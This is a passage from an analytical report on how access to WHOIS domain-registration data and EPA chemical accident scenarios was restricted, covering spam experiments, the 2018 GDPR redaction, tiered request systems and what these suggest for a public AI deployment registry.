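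ICANN's *Third Advisory Concerning v. Verio Litigation* (2001) records that Verio asked ICANN on December 21, 2000 to end Register.com's accreditation. Judge Leval nevertheless wrote that Verio had declined to seek ICANN's help, and that ICANN had known about Register.com's breach and chosen not to enforce compliance. In May 2001, ICANN changed its standard contract so that registrars could prohibit mass marketing by telephone and fax as well as email. The public's right to use WHOIS data had depended on a contract that only ICANN could enforce. A law that opens an AI registry to the public should let users challenge restrictions that go further than the law allows.

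### Google's blocked lookups

In January 2004, the month of the appeal ruling, a rate limit stopped a service unrelated to spam. Google had quietly started letting people look up a domain's owner from its search box. On the evening of January 9, a member of the registrars' mailing list pointed out the feature. Ruiz (2004), in *Whois development*, replied within hours that Network Solutions was blocking most of the queries, "and rightfully so". Ruiz, who worked for the registrar Go Daddy, didn't see why registrars should provide the infrastructure for other companies' ventures.

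Google sent its users' queries through Ratite.com, a lookup site run by a software engineer, Gary Moore. Network Solutions limited each outside site's daily queries to an undisclosed number, which Moore put at about 1,000. He told a reporter that his site had reached the limit within an hour. Search Engine Journal reported that Google withdrew the feature after a couple of days and showed advertisements for registrars instead. Tom Barrett of the registrar EnCirca, writing on the mailing list about an hour after Ruiz, insisted that there was no new feature, only a sponsored link to Network Solutions (Barrett 2004). He may have been looking at one of those advertisements.

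The cap treated everyone who used Google's feature as a single user because their queries all came through one site, so k in the harvesting formula was 1 for all of them together. A spammer with ten addresses would have had ten times the allowance. A cap per address is therefore hardest on services that openly pass on queries for many people. A registry could avoid this by giving known intermediaries accounts with higher limits, much like the exemptions Bastin suggested in 1999.

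Mitchell, Network Solutions' chief executive, said the cap protected customers' privacy and that he didn't care who was trying to mine the data. Moore suspected that spam was partly an excuse to keep visitors on the company's site, although he too blocked addresses that sent more than several queries a second. Battelle Media's *Interesting Twist* (2004) also doubted that server load explained the block. Network Solutions turned people who looked up a name into customers, but on Google they might see a rival's advertisement first. Both motives are plausible, and the cap would have blocked Google either way.

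Google offered WHOIS results again in April 2008, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Partners With Domain Tools For Whois Information* (2008). Clicking a result took users to Domain Tools, a WHOIS lookup site.

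## Did restricting WHOIS reduce spam? The 2002 and 2007 tests

The first published test of whether spammers took addresses from WHOIS appears to date from 2002, about four years after registries and registrars began restricting WHOIS. That year, investigators from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and its law-enforcement partners created 250 email addresses and planted them in 175 places online, including web pages, chat rooms, dating sites and WHOIS records. A joint team called Northeast Netforce monitored the addresses for six weeks, according to the FTC (2002).

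The 250 addresses received 3,349 spam messages, but the ones in WHOIS received none. The FTC's *Email Address Harvesting*, a consumer alert from that November, reports that spam reached 86% of the addresses posted on web pages and the same share of those in newsgroups, compared with 50% on free personal web pages, 27% on message boards and 9% in email directories. One address in a chat room received spam nine minutes after its first use.

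The lack of spam to the WHOIS addresses is weaker evidence than it looks, because the alert does not give the number of addresses placed there. If there were ten, each with a 25% chance of receiving spam within six weeks, all ten would still escape it about 6% of the time. Verio had been harvesting WHOIS on a large scale two years earlier, so somebody wanted the data. The test is better evidence that spammers preferred web pages, where a program could collect many addresses without looking up domains one by one.

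### The 2007 experiment

ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee got a very different result in *Is the WHOIS Service a Source for email Addresses for Spammers?* (2007), which engineers usually cite as SAC023. Ram Mohan of the registry company Afilias designed the experiment, which ran for 90 days from February 12, 2007. The committee made up domain names by joining random newspaper words or mixing letters with digits. It gave each domain a contact address with a random username and published that address nowhere else. A spammer could get the address only from WHOIS, from the registrar or a reseller, or by guessing.

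The committee tested two kinds of protection. The first was query limits, which made automated lookups harder. The .org domain capped lookups from each network address, and Germany's .de domain made users accept conditions before they saw a record. The second was a substitute contact address, where the registrar replaced the registrant's details in the public record with its own. Such services commonly filter out spam before mail reaches the registrant.

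Each row below covers ten domains, with five names under each of two endings. The averages, medians and ratios are calculated from the committee's counts.

| Protection | Endings | Spam to registrants' contact addresses | Average per domain | Median | Spam to all other addresses at the domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | .com, .info | 83,016 | 8,302 | 7,342 | 195,354 |
| Query limits | .org, .de | 1,404 | 140 | 65 | 1,475 |
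| Substitute address | .com, .info | 118 | 12 | 10 | 166 |
| Both | .org, .de | 19 | 2 | 2 | 22 |

Contact addresses at unprotected domains received 59 times as much spam as those at domains with query limits, 704 times as much as those with a substitute address, and about 4,400 times as much as those with both. The committee described these reductions as two, three and nearly four orders of magnitude, which fits the totals for all mail to each domain better than the counts for contact addresses alone.

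The committee concluded that publishing an address in WHOIS "virtually assures" that it will receive spam. It did not think WHOIS was the main source of spammers' addresses, and did not compare it with other sources. It pointed out that the FTC's study was nearly five years old. The 2007 test also ran more than twice as long as the FTC's.

### Endings, filters and small groups

The 59-fold difference cannot be attributed entirely to query limits, because the domains with limits had different endings from those without. The ending alone could matter a great deal. Among the unprotected domains, contact addresses under .com received an average of 13,630 messages, compared with 2,973 under .info. However, .info was partly protected, because its registry limited queries on port 43, the channel that WHOIS programs use, but not on its web page. Germany's registry did not publish its zone file, so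 harvesters lacked the list of names that Verio's method relied on. That may have protected .de domains more than the page of conditions did.

The comparison for substitute addresses is cleaner because the committee tested domains with and without a substitute within each pair of endings. With a substitute, spam to contact addresses was 704 times lower under .com and .info, and 74 times lower under .org and .de, where query limits were already in place.

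Some of that reduction came from filtering, though. According to the committee, registrars' filters were often 95% to 99% effective. A 99% filter would cut spam 100-fold by itself, so hiding the address would account for only a further sevenfold reduction under .com and .info, or 35-fold with a 95% filter. In a later FTC test, reported by eWeek, addresses at an internet provider without filters received 8,885 spam messages in five weeks, compared with 1,208 and 422 at two providers with filters.

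Mail to the other addresses at each domain is a further reason for caution. It fell from 195,354 messages to 166 under the same two endings, although substituting one contact address should do little directly to stop mail to invented usernames. Filtering might explain part of the fall. Spammers may also have started guessing usernames only after harvesting one address and learning that the domain accepted mail. The committee drew no conclusion about WHOIS from these messages.

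Each group had only ten domains, so single domains had a large effect on the averages. One .com domain received a third of the spam sent to unprotected contact addresses, and one .org domain received nearly half of the spam in its group. The gap between those two groups is still unlikely to be chance, because even the least-spammed unprotected address received 929 messages, while the most-spammed address behind query limits received 671.

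The committee's report contradicts itself on which protection worked better. Its formal findings call substitute addresses somewhat more effective, but its comparison of results says the data favour query limits, while warning that the study was not detailed enough to be sure. The counts favour substitute addresses by about 12 to 1, so the stated preference for query limits looks like a mistake. The warning is sound, because the 12-to-1 ratio compares domains with different endings as well as different protections.

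Two of the report's tables also give different totals for messages to all addresses at the unprotected domains. One gives 278,370, and the other, which sorts the messages by type, gives 271,170. The difference is less than 3%, too small to affect any of the comparisons.

### The Carnegie Mellon study

ICANN later commissioned a larger study from Carnegie Mellon University, reported in Leontiadis and Christin's *Empirically Measuring WHOIS Misuse* (2014). It began with a survey of 1,619 domain holders. Only 57 replied, and 43.9% of them reported misuse of their WHOIS data. People who had suffered misuse had more reason to reply, and registrants can seldom be sure where a spammer found their address. The researchers used the survey mainly to decide what to measure in an experiment.

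The researchers registered 400 domains at 16 registrars in mid-2012, spread evenly across .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz. Each domain had a different fictitious registrant, whose unique email address appeared only in WHOIS. Over six months, 70.5% of the domains received spam at the published address, but only 15% received any at usernames that the researchers had never published. Both kinds of mail went to the same server, which had no spam filter, so this comparison avoids the filtering problem in the 2007 experiment. It is good evidence that publishing an address in WHOIS leads to spam.

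Published addresses received much less spam than in 2007. They received 7,221 messages, or about 18 per domain, while the unprotected domains in the committee's experiment received 8,302 each in half the time. Spam may have declined, or the committee may have happened to pick domains that attracted unusually large amounts of it. Either way, the 2007 figure is a poor guide to how much spam a WHOIS listing normally brings.

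Even the average of 18 messages per domain is misleading, because 80% of the spam went to the 25 domains registered through one registrar. Those domains received roughly 230 messages each, and the rest roughly four each. The registrar was one of four whose customer agreements mentioned possible use of WHOIS data for marketing. Leontiadis and Christin suggest that such use could plausibly explain the difference, but they did not establish that it does. If the registrar did pass on its customers' details, no limit on public queries would have protected those customers.

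The researchers also gave the fictitious registrants telephone numbers and postal addresses. They collected 674 voicemails and could attribute 39 to WHOIS, 30 of them from a single company selling website advertising. Only four letters were clearly addressed to the fictitious registrants. All the postal addresses were in the United States, so the study provides little evidence about postal spam elsewhere. A substitute email address would not have stopped any of these calls or letters.

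The researchers tested for query limits by sending batches of 1,000 lookups to each of the 16 registrars and to the three registries that held full contact records. Six registrars had no defence. The registrars that blocked users did so after 83 queries on average, while one registry allowed only four. ICANNWiki's *Whois Anti-Harvesting Techniques* notes that such low limits cause trouble for well-intentioned users and for ICANN's own monitoring.

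The researchers then estimated the effect of these defences with a regression that controlled for domain ending, price, registrar and type of name. The odds of a domain receiving any spam were 2.3 times higher without a defence. For example, if 60% of protected domains received spam, about 78% of otherwise similar unprotected ones would. This effect is modest beside the 59-fold difference of 2007, but the two are not directly comparable because the committee counted messages, whereas the researchers looked only at whether a domain received any.

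The regression separates the effect of defences from the effect of domain endings better than the committee's experiment did, but not completely. The registries for .org, .info and .biz held the full records, so all domains under each of those endings had the same defence. Only .com and .net had domains with different defences under the same ending. Endings clearly mattered here too, since 94% of .biz domains received spam, compared with 56% of .org domains.

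### Redacted records and the .us domain

After registrars removed most personal details from public WHOIS in 2018, researchers could compare public and redacted records. *Decoding GDPR's Impact on WHOIS Data and Spam Emails* (Sattler, 2025) describes a year-long experiment with 66 domains under .com, .xyz and .shop. Domains with public contact data received an average of 12.76 spam emails, compared with 0.12 for those with redacted data. If the two groups were the same size, the totals were about 420 and four emails.

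This is the most direct test of hiding a contact field, because Sattler designed it so that only the visibility of the data differed. The size of the effect varied by registrar and may not carry over to other domain endings, since more than 92% of the spam to public addresses went to .com domains and .shop domains received none. Spam volume was low, at about one message a month for a public address.

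Contact data for .us, the United States' own domain, stayed public after most other domains hid theirs. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the government agency that oversees .us, bans privacy and proxy services there, so registrants cannot use a registrar's substitute address. In 2023 the agency asked for comments on a gateway that would require users to give an email address, state a legitimate purpose and accept terms before looking up .us data (NTIA, 2023). In its formal notice, NTIA acknowledged that anonymous users could use the data to spam, phish or harass registrants.

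The .us data was still open in February 2025, when M3AAWG (2025), an anti-abuse industry group, commented on the future of .us. It sympathised with some privacy concerns but wanted the widest access the law allowed, partly because people have an interest in avoiding spam and scams. Registry Services describes technical measures against collecting .us data in its *Privacy Policy*, but admits that it "cannot prevent misuse" of what is public. Under the headline "Spammers feast on .us Whois data", the trade news site Domain Name Wire called registering a .us domain untenable for consumers.

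The .us domain has technical safeguards on WHOIS queries but no substitute for the contact field, and its registrants apparently still receive a lot of spam. Nobody seems to have published a controlled count, though, and complaints alone are not enough to tell how much worse the spam would be without the safeguards.

Researchers may soon lose a chance to measure whether restricting WHOIS reduces spam. The new .us operator's contract took effect on September 30, 2026, and forbids leaving registrants' data openly available online, according to Domain Brief's *Identity Digital übernimmt .us, alle Registrare müssen sich neu akkreditieren* (2026). The handover may take up to nine months and covers more than 2.4 million names. Researchers could register test domains before and after the change and compare the spam each set receives.

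### Restricting queries or replacing the field

There is stronger evidence for protecting email addresses by replacing or redacting them than by limiting queries, as expected from how each method works. A rate limit slows harvesters down, but they need only one successful lookup per address and can then sell the address to others, after which the limit no longer protects the registrant. If harvesters collect a substitute address instead, the registrar can filter its mail or change it without exposing the registrant's own address.

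A contact address can be replaced because it only has to get a message to the right person. The sensitive fields in Marrow Bay Water's record, such as purpose and permissions, have no such substitute. A registry could describe the purpose more vaguely, but residents would then learn less about what the system does. The spam experiments therefore support using role addresses in an AI registry, but they are not evidence that the public would lose as little if its other fields were masked.

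The case for query limits may also be weaker for AI deployments. Leontiadis and Christin argue that WHOIS records are worth so little to those who misuse them that even a slight extra cost can make harvesting unprofitable. But one water company's record could be worth far more to an extortion gang than one email address is to a spammer. The gang could also wait longer between queries.

None of these experiments tested wildcard search or compared directories with and without name or contact searches. The central .com registry had dropped its contact searches by February 2000, but seven years later, unprotected .com addresses in the committee's experiment still received an average of 13,630 spam messages each in 90 days. Ending those searches had not stopped harvesting, though it may have reduced it.

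A deployment registry could test wildcard search before opening it to everyone. It could plant fictitious records with unique contact addresses, let half appear in keyword searches and make the rest available only by exact lookup. The trial need not be expensive. Sattler's *Exploring the Impact of WHOIS Data Redaction on Unsolicited Emails* (2024) estimated the cost of its 66 domains at well under €500. The planted addresses would reveal spam and phishing, but not an attacker who used the search to find a real water company and never wrote to the listed contact.

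## The 2018 redaction of WHOIS and access by request

In May 2018, most of the world's large registrars removed their customers' names, addresses and telephone numbers from public WHOIS records. Earlier restrictions had made records harder to search or collect in bulk. The 2018 redaction removed these details even from exact lookups, so it affected people checking a single domain as much as those collecting records automatically.

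WHOIS was redacted because of privacy law, though the redaction was later found to reduce spam as well. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018. It covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person" and requires a company to have a legal ground, such as consent, before disclosing that information. Silence does not count as consent. Registrars had published customers' home addresses because their contracts with ICANN required it, and it was doubtful that such a contract gave them a legal ground. European data protection authorities had objected to open WHOIS since at least 2003, but the GDPR added fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Rate limits could not solve this problem because showing a person's details to even one stranger is a disclosure.

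ICANN published its response, the Temporary Specification for gTLD Registration Data, on May 17, eight days before the law took effect. (A gTLD is a generic top-level domain, such as .com or .org.) Registrars still had to collect the same details but now had to withhold most of them from the public unless the customer agreed to publish them. The table shows how the old and new rules apply to Ana Kowalczyk's dental website.

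| Field | Old rules | Temporary Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | lowmarsh-dental.example | lowmarsh-dental.example |
| Registrar | Northgate Names | Northgate Names |
| Registrant's name | Ana Kowalczyk | Redacted for privacy |
| Organisation | Lowmarsh Dental | Lowmarsh Dental |
| Street, city and postcode | Her full address | Redacted for privacy |
| Country | Ireland | Ireland |
| Telephone | Her mobile number | Redacted for privacy |
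| Email | Her own address | Link to a contact form |

A patient can still check that the site belongs to Lowmarsh Dental and send it a message. But an investigator can no longer get Kowalczyk's name or email address from this record to run a reverse lookup.

### How much disappeared

*From WHOIS to WHOWAS* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) measured the change with 1.2 billion WHOIS records about 267 million domains. A security company collected the records between January 2018 and December 2019, looking up each domain when the company first saw someone try to reach it.

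The researchers identified redacted records by their similarity to one another, since real contact details vary. Searching for the word "redacted" would have missed many records, because registrars used many different phrases, including "statutory masking enabled". The program took each registrar's or registry's records for one week and separated registrants in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) from everyone else. It then grouped records with similar text. A record that fitted no group probably contained real details. Because a customer with hundreds of domains could also form a group, the program looked for personal names within groups and counted any group containing one as unprotected. The researchers classed a provider as fully compliant if fewer than 5% of its European records looked unprotected in more than 40 weeks of 2019.

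On 50,000 records the researchers labelled by hand, the program missed 1,027 of the 5,647 unprotected records and wrongly flagged 71 others. It therefore tended to make providers look slightly more compliant than they were. In a separate test, it still put all 20 providers in the right category.

Of the 143 large registrars and registries in the main analysis, 124 (87%) were fully compliant. That figure counts providers, not records. The closest thing to a count of records is the hand-labelled sample of 1,000 European records from each of 50 large providers, taken in December 2019. About 89% of those records were redacted. At GoDaddy, the share of European records that looked unprotected fell from 90% in the first week of January 2018 to 0.2% in early August.

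At least 80 of the 124 compliant providers also redacted the records of people outside Europe. Lu and colleagues report this as 64.5%, but only 88 of the 124 had enough non-European records to test, and 80 is 91% of those. European registrants held only about 12% of the domains in the data, so the law that protected them had also removed most other registrants' records from public view.

The Temporary Specification allowed registrars to redact every customer's record but did not require it. A large registrar told the researchers that a week was too short to work out which customers the law covered, so redacting everyone was safest. It also expected other privacy laws, such as California's, and wanted to avoid doing the work twice. AI registries would probably over-redact too if a law required them to hide sensitive deployments and gave them little time to identify them.

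Some registrars also removed the means of contacting a domain's holder. Of 73 compliant registrars, 52 offered a web form or a forwarding address for each domain, 15 offered only a shared address or a request site, and six offered nothing. The researchers registered domains at 20 leading registrars and wrote to themselves through the forms and forwarding addresses. The messages arrived, but replying revealed the registrant's real address.

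The GDPR protects people, not companies, but ICANN has never required registrars to distinguish between them. Governments have repeatedly asked ICANN to make registrars publish companies' details. In August 2026 its board replied that the existing policy would stand, according to Domain Brief's *Bei der Unterscheidung juristischer Personen bleibt vorerst alles beim Alten*. The distinction matters for AI registries because most operators of frontier deployments will be organisations. The GDPR, which led to the largest WHOIS restriction, would justify hiding the name of Marrow Bay Water's duty officer, but not what the company's AI system does or which equipment it can control.

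### How RDAP supports tiers

WHOIS returns a block of text, usually the same one to everybody. RDAP, which engineers standardised in 2015, returns separately labelled fields over the web, so a server can easily leave some out. A tiered lookup would work like this:

1. An investigator logs in through an identity provider, an organisation that the registry trusts to vouch for its members, such as a police agency.
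2. The identity provider sends the registry's server a signed statement of who she is and which purposes she is allowed to claim.
3. She asks for lowmarsh-dental.example and gives her purpose, such as a criminal investigation.
4. The server compares her identity and purpose with the registry's rules, which list the fields open to each tier.
5. The server returns those fields and marks the ones it has withheld.

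The standards define how to carry out these steps but leave each operator to decide who belongs in which tier. Lu and colleagues found no instructions for getting authorised on the systems running at the time. On January 28, 2025, ICANN stopped requiring registries and registrars to provide WHOIS for generic domains, and RDAP became the official source. RDAP's answers were better structured, but the public still saw the same redacted fields, and people entitled to see more data still had no common login.

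RDAP also supports searches, though an operator may switch them off and return an error. A user can put an asterisk after the opening letters of a domain and receive every match, or search for people by name. An extension published in 2024 adds full reverse lookup. These searches resemble the ones SRI's server accepted in 1985. The RDAP query standard warns that searches use more memory, processing and bandwidth than lookups, so abusers could overload the server, and that search results can reveal relationships between records that nobody would otherwise notice. It suggests limiting search to identified users, whose access the operator can revoke if they misbehave.

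ICANN's registry contracts similarly make search optional and require any registry that offers it to prevent abuse, for example by admitting only authorised users. Registries can therefore still offer wildcard search and reverse lookup but limit them to known users. Network Solutions could not have done this in 1999 without building its own account system.

### The planned central system

In October 2020, the council of the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), which makes policy for generic domains within ICANN, proposed a System for Standardized Access/Disclosure (SSAD) to handle requests for the hidden data. It would have accredited everyone requesting data and passed their requests through a central gateway. The gateway would have recommended whether to disclose the data, and some decisions would have been automatic. Requesters would have paid most of the cost, so that registrants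 did not have to pay for others to see their details.

ICANN's January 2022 assessment estimated that the system would cost between $14 million and $107 million a year to run, depending on how many people used it. Checking requesters' identities was a primary cause of the expense, according to the GNSO's *RDRS Standing Committee Findings Report* (2025). The committee suggested that groups such as police forces could verify their own members, which would move much of the work and cost to them.

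ICANN's *RDRS Standing Committee Work Session* (2024) records the committee's view that the main difficulty was weighing a requester's need against the registrant's privacy. Identity checks would not remove that difficulty. Someone would still have to review each request, because even a verified police officer may ask for data without a good enough reason.

### The Registration Data Request Service

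ICANN built a much simpler system, the Registration Data Request Service (RDRS), to measure demand. It opened on November 28, 2023. A user enters a domain, fills in a form and explains the request. The service passes the request to the registrar, which decides whether to release the data. The service does not verify users' identities, charge a fee or return data automatically. Registrars can choose whether to take part.

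ICANN (2026) reports that by the end of the two-year pilot, users had looked up more than 40,400 domains and submitted over 3,700 requests. Trademark and copyright owners made 32% of the requests and law enforcement made 16%. ICANN reports that registrars approved 26% and denied 55%. The remaining 19% were partially approved or concerned data that was already public.

That account of the last 19% appears to be wrong. Domain Brief gives results for the 3,337 requests that registrars had closed: 29% approved, 61% denied, 9% already public and 1% partially approved. Those percentages match ICANN's approval and denial figures only if ICANN counted all 3,700 requests, including those still open. About half of the remaining 19% would then be requests without a final answer.

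Most people who tried the service never got as far as a request. The GNSO committee traced what happened to the 32,690 lookups made up to June 2025:

| Result of the lookup | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Domain not found | 3,294 | 10% |
| Ending not covered, such as a country's domain | 13,528 | 41% |
| Registrar not taking part | 7,812 | 24% |
| Request possible | 8,056 | 25% |

Users went on to submit 3,264 requests, and registrars fully approved 837, or one for every 39 lookups. Some users had only wanted to see what was possible, and others gave up on the form.

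Approvals took a median of two days and an average of about eight. Refusals took a median of four days and an average of 16, and one in ten took at least 54 days. The averages are much higher than the medians because a few requests took months. Even the median wait would be too long for someone tracing a phishing site that will be abandoned within a day or two.

Participation rose and then fell during the pilot. At the start, 56 registrars holding 51% of generic domains took part. This peaked at 95 registrars with 60% in February 2025 and ended at 80 registrars with 46%. Tucows, a registrar group with around 10 million domains, left in March 2025. Network Solutions and Register.com, whose disputes shaped WHOIS in 1999 and 2000, left in June (Murphy, 2025, *Huge registrars flee from RDRS*). The service received only 68 requests that month.

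ICANN spent $1.65 million on development and $685,000 on the first ten months of operation. Murphy also estimated that the first year cost between about $300 and $3,200 per request, depending on whether half the development cost is included and whether only approved requests are counted. This excludes the time registrars and requesters spent. An exact lookup in the old WHOIS took a second and cost almost nothing.

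The low numbers may understate demand for the data. The committee noted in 2024 that many requests still went directly to registrars, and the service could not handle most of the domains that users entered. But the numbers weakened the case for an expensive central system. According to Tucows, the ICANN board eventually decided against SSAD because the expected use did not justify the cost.

### Where access stands in December 2026

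On March 12, 2026, the board declined to adopt the SSAD proposals. This sent them back for revision, and a team must deliver new ones by February 2027, according to the GNSO Council. The board wants the revised system to be compulsory for registrars and to cover data held by their own privacy and proxy services. It also wants binding response times for urgent requests and a way to verify police officers. ICANN's chair told the council that the RDRS will meanwhile continue until November 2027 (Sinha, 2026).

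In May 2026, ICANN added a rule that registries and registrars must answer urgent requests from verified law enforcement within 24 hours when they involve threats to life, serious injury, critical infrastructure or child exploitation. ICANN cannot enforce the rule yet because it has no way to verify the officers. It planned to begin testing the FBI's and INTERPOL's login systems this month, without live requests, according to CircleID's *ICANN to Test FBI and INTERPOL Authentication Systems*. Even verified officers will have no automatic right to the data. More than eight years after the redaction, the first step of the tiered lookup described above is still at the testing stage for the group with the strongest claim to access.

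People can complain to ICANN if a registrar refuses or ignores their disclosure request, but few do. ICANN has enforced new rules on handling these requests since August 2025. Its *gTLD Registration Data Disclosure Requirements Post‑Registration Data Policy* (2026) reports 77 complaints between September 2025 and March 2026. ICANN closed 47 as out of scope, often because the complainant had no evidence of having made a request, and investigated 26.

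The EU has gone further than ICANN. Article 28 of its NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law adopted in December 2022, requires registries and domain sellers to publish non-personal registration data. They must also give specific records to "legitimate access seekers" who make a lawful and properly justified request, and must reply to every request within 72 hours. According to the preamble, access should be free. At least half of the approvals through the RDRS would have met a 72-hour limit, and at least half of the refusals would have missed it.

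NIS2 leaves the registrar or registry to judge each request, and a prompt refusal meets the deadline for replying. It also depends on national laws, which most member states failed to pass by the October 2024 deadline. Even so, it has already led Germany's .de registry to show the details of companies and other organisations since December 2025, and Austria's registry planned to do the same from October 1, 2026, according to Domain Brief. An AI registry could likewise publish organisations' details by default and require a request for individuals' details.

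### Investigators' losses and registrars' replies

Before 2018, investigators could often use reverse lookup to link a scammer's sites even when the registration details were false, because scammers reused the same false details. Redaction replaced those details with the same placeholder text across records, so a scammer's record can now look the same as an honest registrant's.

Lu and colleagues tried to estimate how much security research had depended on the redacted fields. They collected 4,304 papers published at five leading conferences since 2005 and found 51 that used domain WHOIS data. Of those, 35 (69%) needed fields that registrars now redact. Researchers had used these fields to group scam domains, train systems to detect malicious sites and warn the owners of vulnerable ones. The other 16 papers used only fields such as the creation date and registrar, which remain public.

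This is good evidence that researchers relied on the data, but it doesn't show how much worse their methods became without it. Lu and colleagues did not rerun any of the detection systems on redacted records. They cite practitioners who consider the remaining information good enough for tracing threats, and investigators who say tracing criminals now takes much longer.

Access by request has not made up for the loss. In an earlier survey that Lu and colleagues cite, WHOIS providers denied over 70% of requests, sometimes because the requester had no court order. The RDRS refusal rate of 61% is lower but still high. The ICANN Business Constituency's *BC Comment on RDRS Standing Committee Report* (2025) called the denials particularly concerning and asked registrars to give more specific reasons for them. It also complained that businesses often have no recourse when a privacy or proxy service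 holds the data.

Registrars reply that many requests should be refused. By June 2025 they had refused 1,865 RDRS requests, sometimes for more than one reason. They cited legal barriers to disclosure 651 times, and incomplete requests or unanswered questions 639 times. The totals also include test requests from the launch. Tucows said that 20% of its recent requests were misdirected, often by people who wanted help with their own domains. The RDRS had no way to redirect these requests, so they counted as denials.

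Tucows also runs its own request system, where it has disclosed data in about 61% of cases since 2018, roughly twice the RDRS approval rate. Domain Brief cautions that the periods and counting methods differ. The users may differ too, since Tucows charges commercial requesters at least $3,000 a year, and people who pay that much probably know how to write a valid request. Tucows reports that requests fell from just over 2,000 in 2018 to just under 500 in 2025. The totals don't show whether investigators needed the data less or just stopped asking for it.

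The privacy case for refusing requests is strongest when nobody has verified who is asking. Anyone using the RDRS can select "law enforcement" from a menu and then ask the registrar to keep the request confidential. Users asked for confidentiality 413 times up to June 2025. If registrars accepted a "law enforcement" selection without checking it, a violent former partner could secretly obtain someone's home address. A wrong refusal delays an investigator, but a wrongly disclosed address cannot be taken back. This difference justifies some caution, but it hardly justifies making requesters wait 54 days for a refusal.

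Neither side appears to have counted the outcomes that matter most, which are attacks that continued because an investigator couldn't get a record and harm to registrants because someone got one. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that redaction took away reverse lookup, which investigators used widely to find domains they didn't know about. Case-by-case requests cannot replace it, because an investigator must already know about a domain to request its record.

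### Access for those who pay

Companies that had copied WHOIS records before 2018 kept them. Lu and colleagues' study depended on such a collection, which their partner company had been building since 2016. Its records from early 2018 included the names and addresses that registrars later hid. The researchers also mention a 2020 study that used the full WHOIS dataset of DomainTools, the lookup company that Google had linked to in 2008. Subscribers to commercial reverse lookup services can still enter an email address and find domains that once listed it.

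Access therefore moved partly to people who could pay. A bank's fraud team can subscribe to an archive and buy access from Tucows. Tucows may waive its fee for non-commercial and one-time users, but those users still have to wait for an answer and may not get the data. A member of the public who looks up a suspicious online shop sees only the redacted record.

The archives become less useful each year. In Lu and colleagues' data, 37% of the domains were created in 2018 or 2019. The contact details of most registrants who signed up after May 2018 would never have been public, so no archive could have copied them. Phishing investigators often deal with domains only days old, so an archive can help them only if the criminal has reused something from an older registration.

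Old records can do more lasting harm to the people in them. A registrant who has lived at the same address since 2015 may have no personal details in public WHOIS today, but anyone with a subscription to the old records can still find the address. Redaction protected new registrants much better than those whose details had been public for years.

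## Chemical accident plans: public hazard data restricted for security

The people who restricted WHOIS worried mostly about spam, server load, rival companies and privacy. In the same period, US officials restricted a public database of chemical accident plans because they feared someone would use it to choose a plant to attack. They blocked nationwide public searches of the most sensitive data, but anyone can still look up a few plants in a reading room, and people who live or work near a plant can see more.

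The Clean Air Act requires plants that hold large quantities of extremely hazardous chemicals to file a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Over 15,000 facilities had to file one in 2000. More than 12,500 must do so now, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump EPA Moves To Kill System That Protects US From Chemical Disasters*. Each plan includes an off-site consequence analysis, in which the operator estimates the effects a chemical release would have beyond the site, including in the worst case. The analysis gives the distance the harm could reach, the number of people living within it, and the kinds of buildings and landmarks there. The area at risk is called the vulnerable zone. If Marrow Bay Water stored enough chlorine to need a plan, its worst case might be a burst tank whose cloud travels four miles and reaches 30,000 people.

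### The dispute over putting the scenarios online

EPA designed an electronic form to put every plan on the internet. It expected residents and local officials who knew about a hazard to press the plant to reduce it. The FBI and other security agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for a target, according to the Department of Justice and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000). EPA posted the plans without the accident scenarios, but anyone could still request the complete database in electronic form under the Freedom of Information Act and post it online.

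Congress closed that route in August with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999). It exempted the scenarios, and any ranking of plants based on them, from information requests for one year. The exemption became permanent because the government met the Act's condition of issuing access rules within that year. Officials who wilfully published the restricted material could be fined up to $1 million in total for a year's violations, but not imprisoned. Plant owners could still publish their own scenarios, and by August 2000 about 1,000 had told EPA that they had. Most plants also had to hold a public meeting about their plan, or post a summary if they were small businesses, and certify to the FBI that they had done so.

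The law restricted the database more than the facts in it. Officials could still tell residents what a scenario contained, aloud or in writing, as long as they did not hand out pages from the plan or EPA's electronic database. Representative John Dingell said in the House that the danger was a large database on the internet, and that Congress did not mean to stop officials from sharing data about individual plants with their communities.

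### The reading rooms

The access rules took effect on August 4, 2000, and the main provisions were still in force in August 2026, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public access to paper copies of off-site consequence analysis information*. The rules offer four ways to learn about the scenarios. The local emergency planning committee mentioned in the table prepares a district for chemical accidents.

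| Route | What a person can learn | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Federal reading room, any plant | Scenarios for up to 10 plants per calendar month, anywhere in the country | Government photo ID, a signature, and a certification that they are within the limit |
| Federal reading room, local plants | Scenarios for every plant in their committee's district, or whose vulnerable zone extends into it | Proof of where they live or work, and a signature |
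| Local emergency planning committee, if it takes part | The same local scenarios | Nothing, unless the committee chooses to ask |
| Address check online, by telephone or by post | Whether an address might be in a vulnerable zone | Nothing |

Visitors may read and take notes on the paper copies but may not remove or photocopy them. They do not have to give a reason for asking, so officials do not have to weigh requests as registrars do for hidden WHOIS data. Staff keep the sign-in sheets for up to three years but do not index them by name. The rooms had no shared database of visitors when the system began, so the limit of ten facilities a month depended largely on people signing truthfully. That limit appears in both the regulation and the agency's instructions to visitors. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) mistakenly gives it as ten a year.

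The government chose a limit of ten because 82% of the counties with any of these plants had ten or fewer. Residents of the other counties, or people speaking for them, objected to the proposal, and the final rule added unlimited access to local plants. This was a sensible correction because people in the most industrial districts had the greatest need for the data, and a flat limit would have restricted them most.

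At the limit of ten plants a month, one person would need 125 years to copy all 15,000 in the database. A group of 125 people could do it in one year, and the government concluded that the law did not let it apply the limit to organisations instead of individuals. But each member would have to show identification, travel to a reading room every month and copy the scenarios by hand. An attacker who wanted the scenarios for the ten most dangerous plants in the country would also have to guess which plants to ask for, since no public list ranks them.

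The same obstacles affect honest users. A reporter comparing 300 plants across a state would need 30 months unless colleagues shared the work. Congress ordered a separate system for qualified researchers, including those from public interest groups, but barred them from passing on any of the data.

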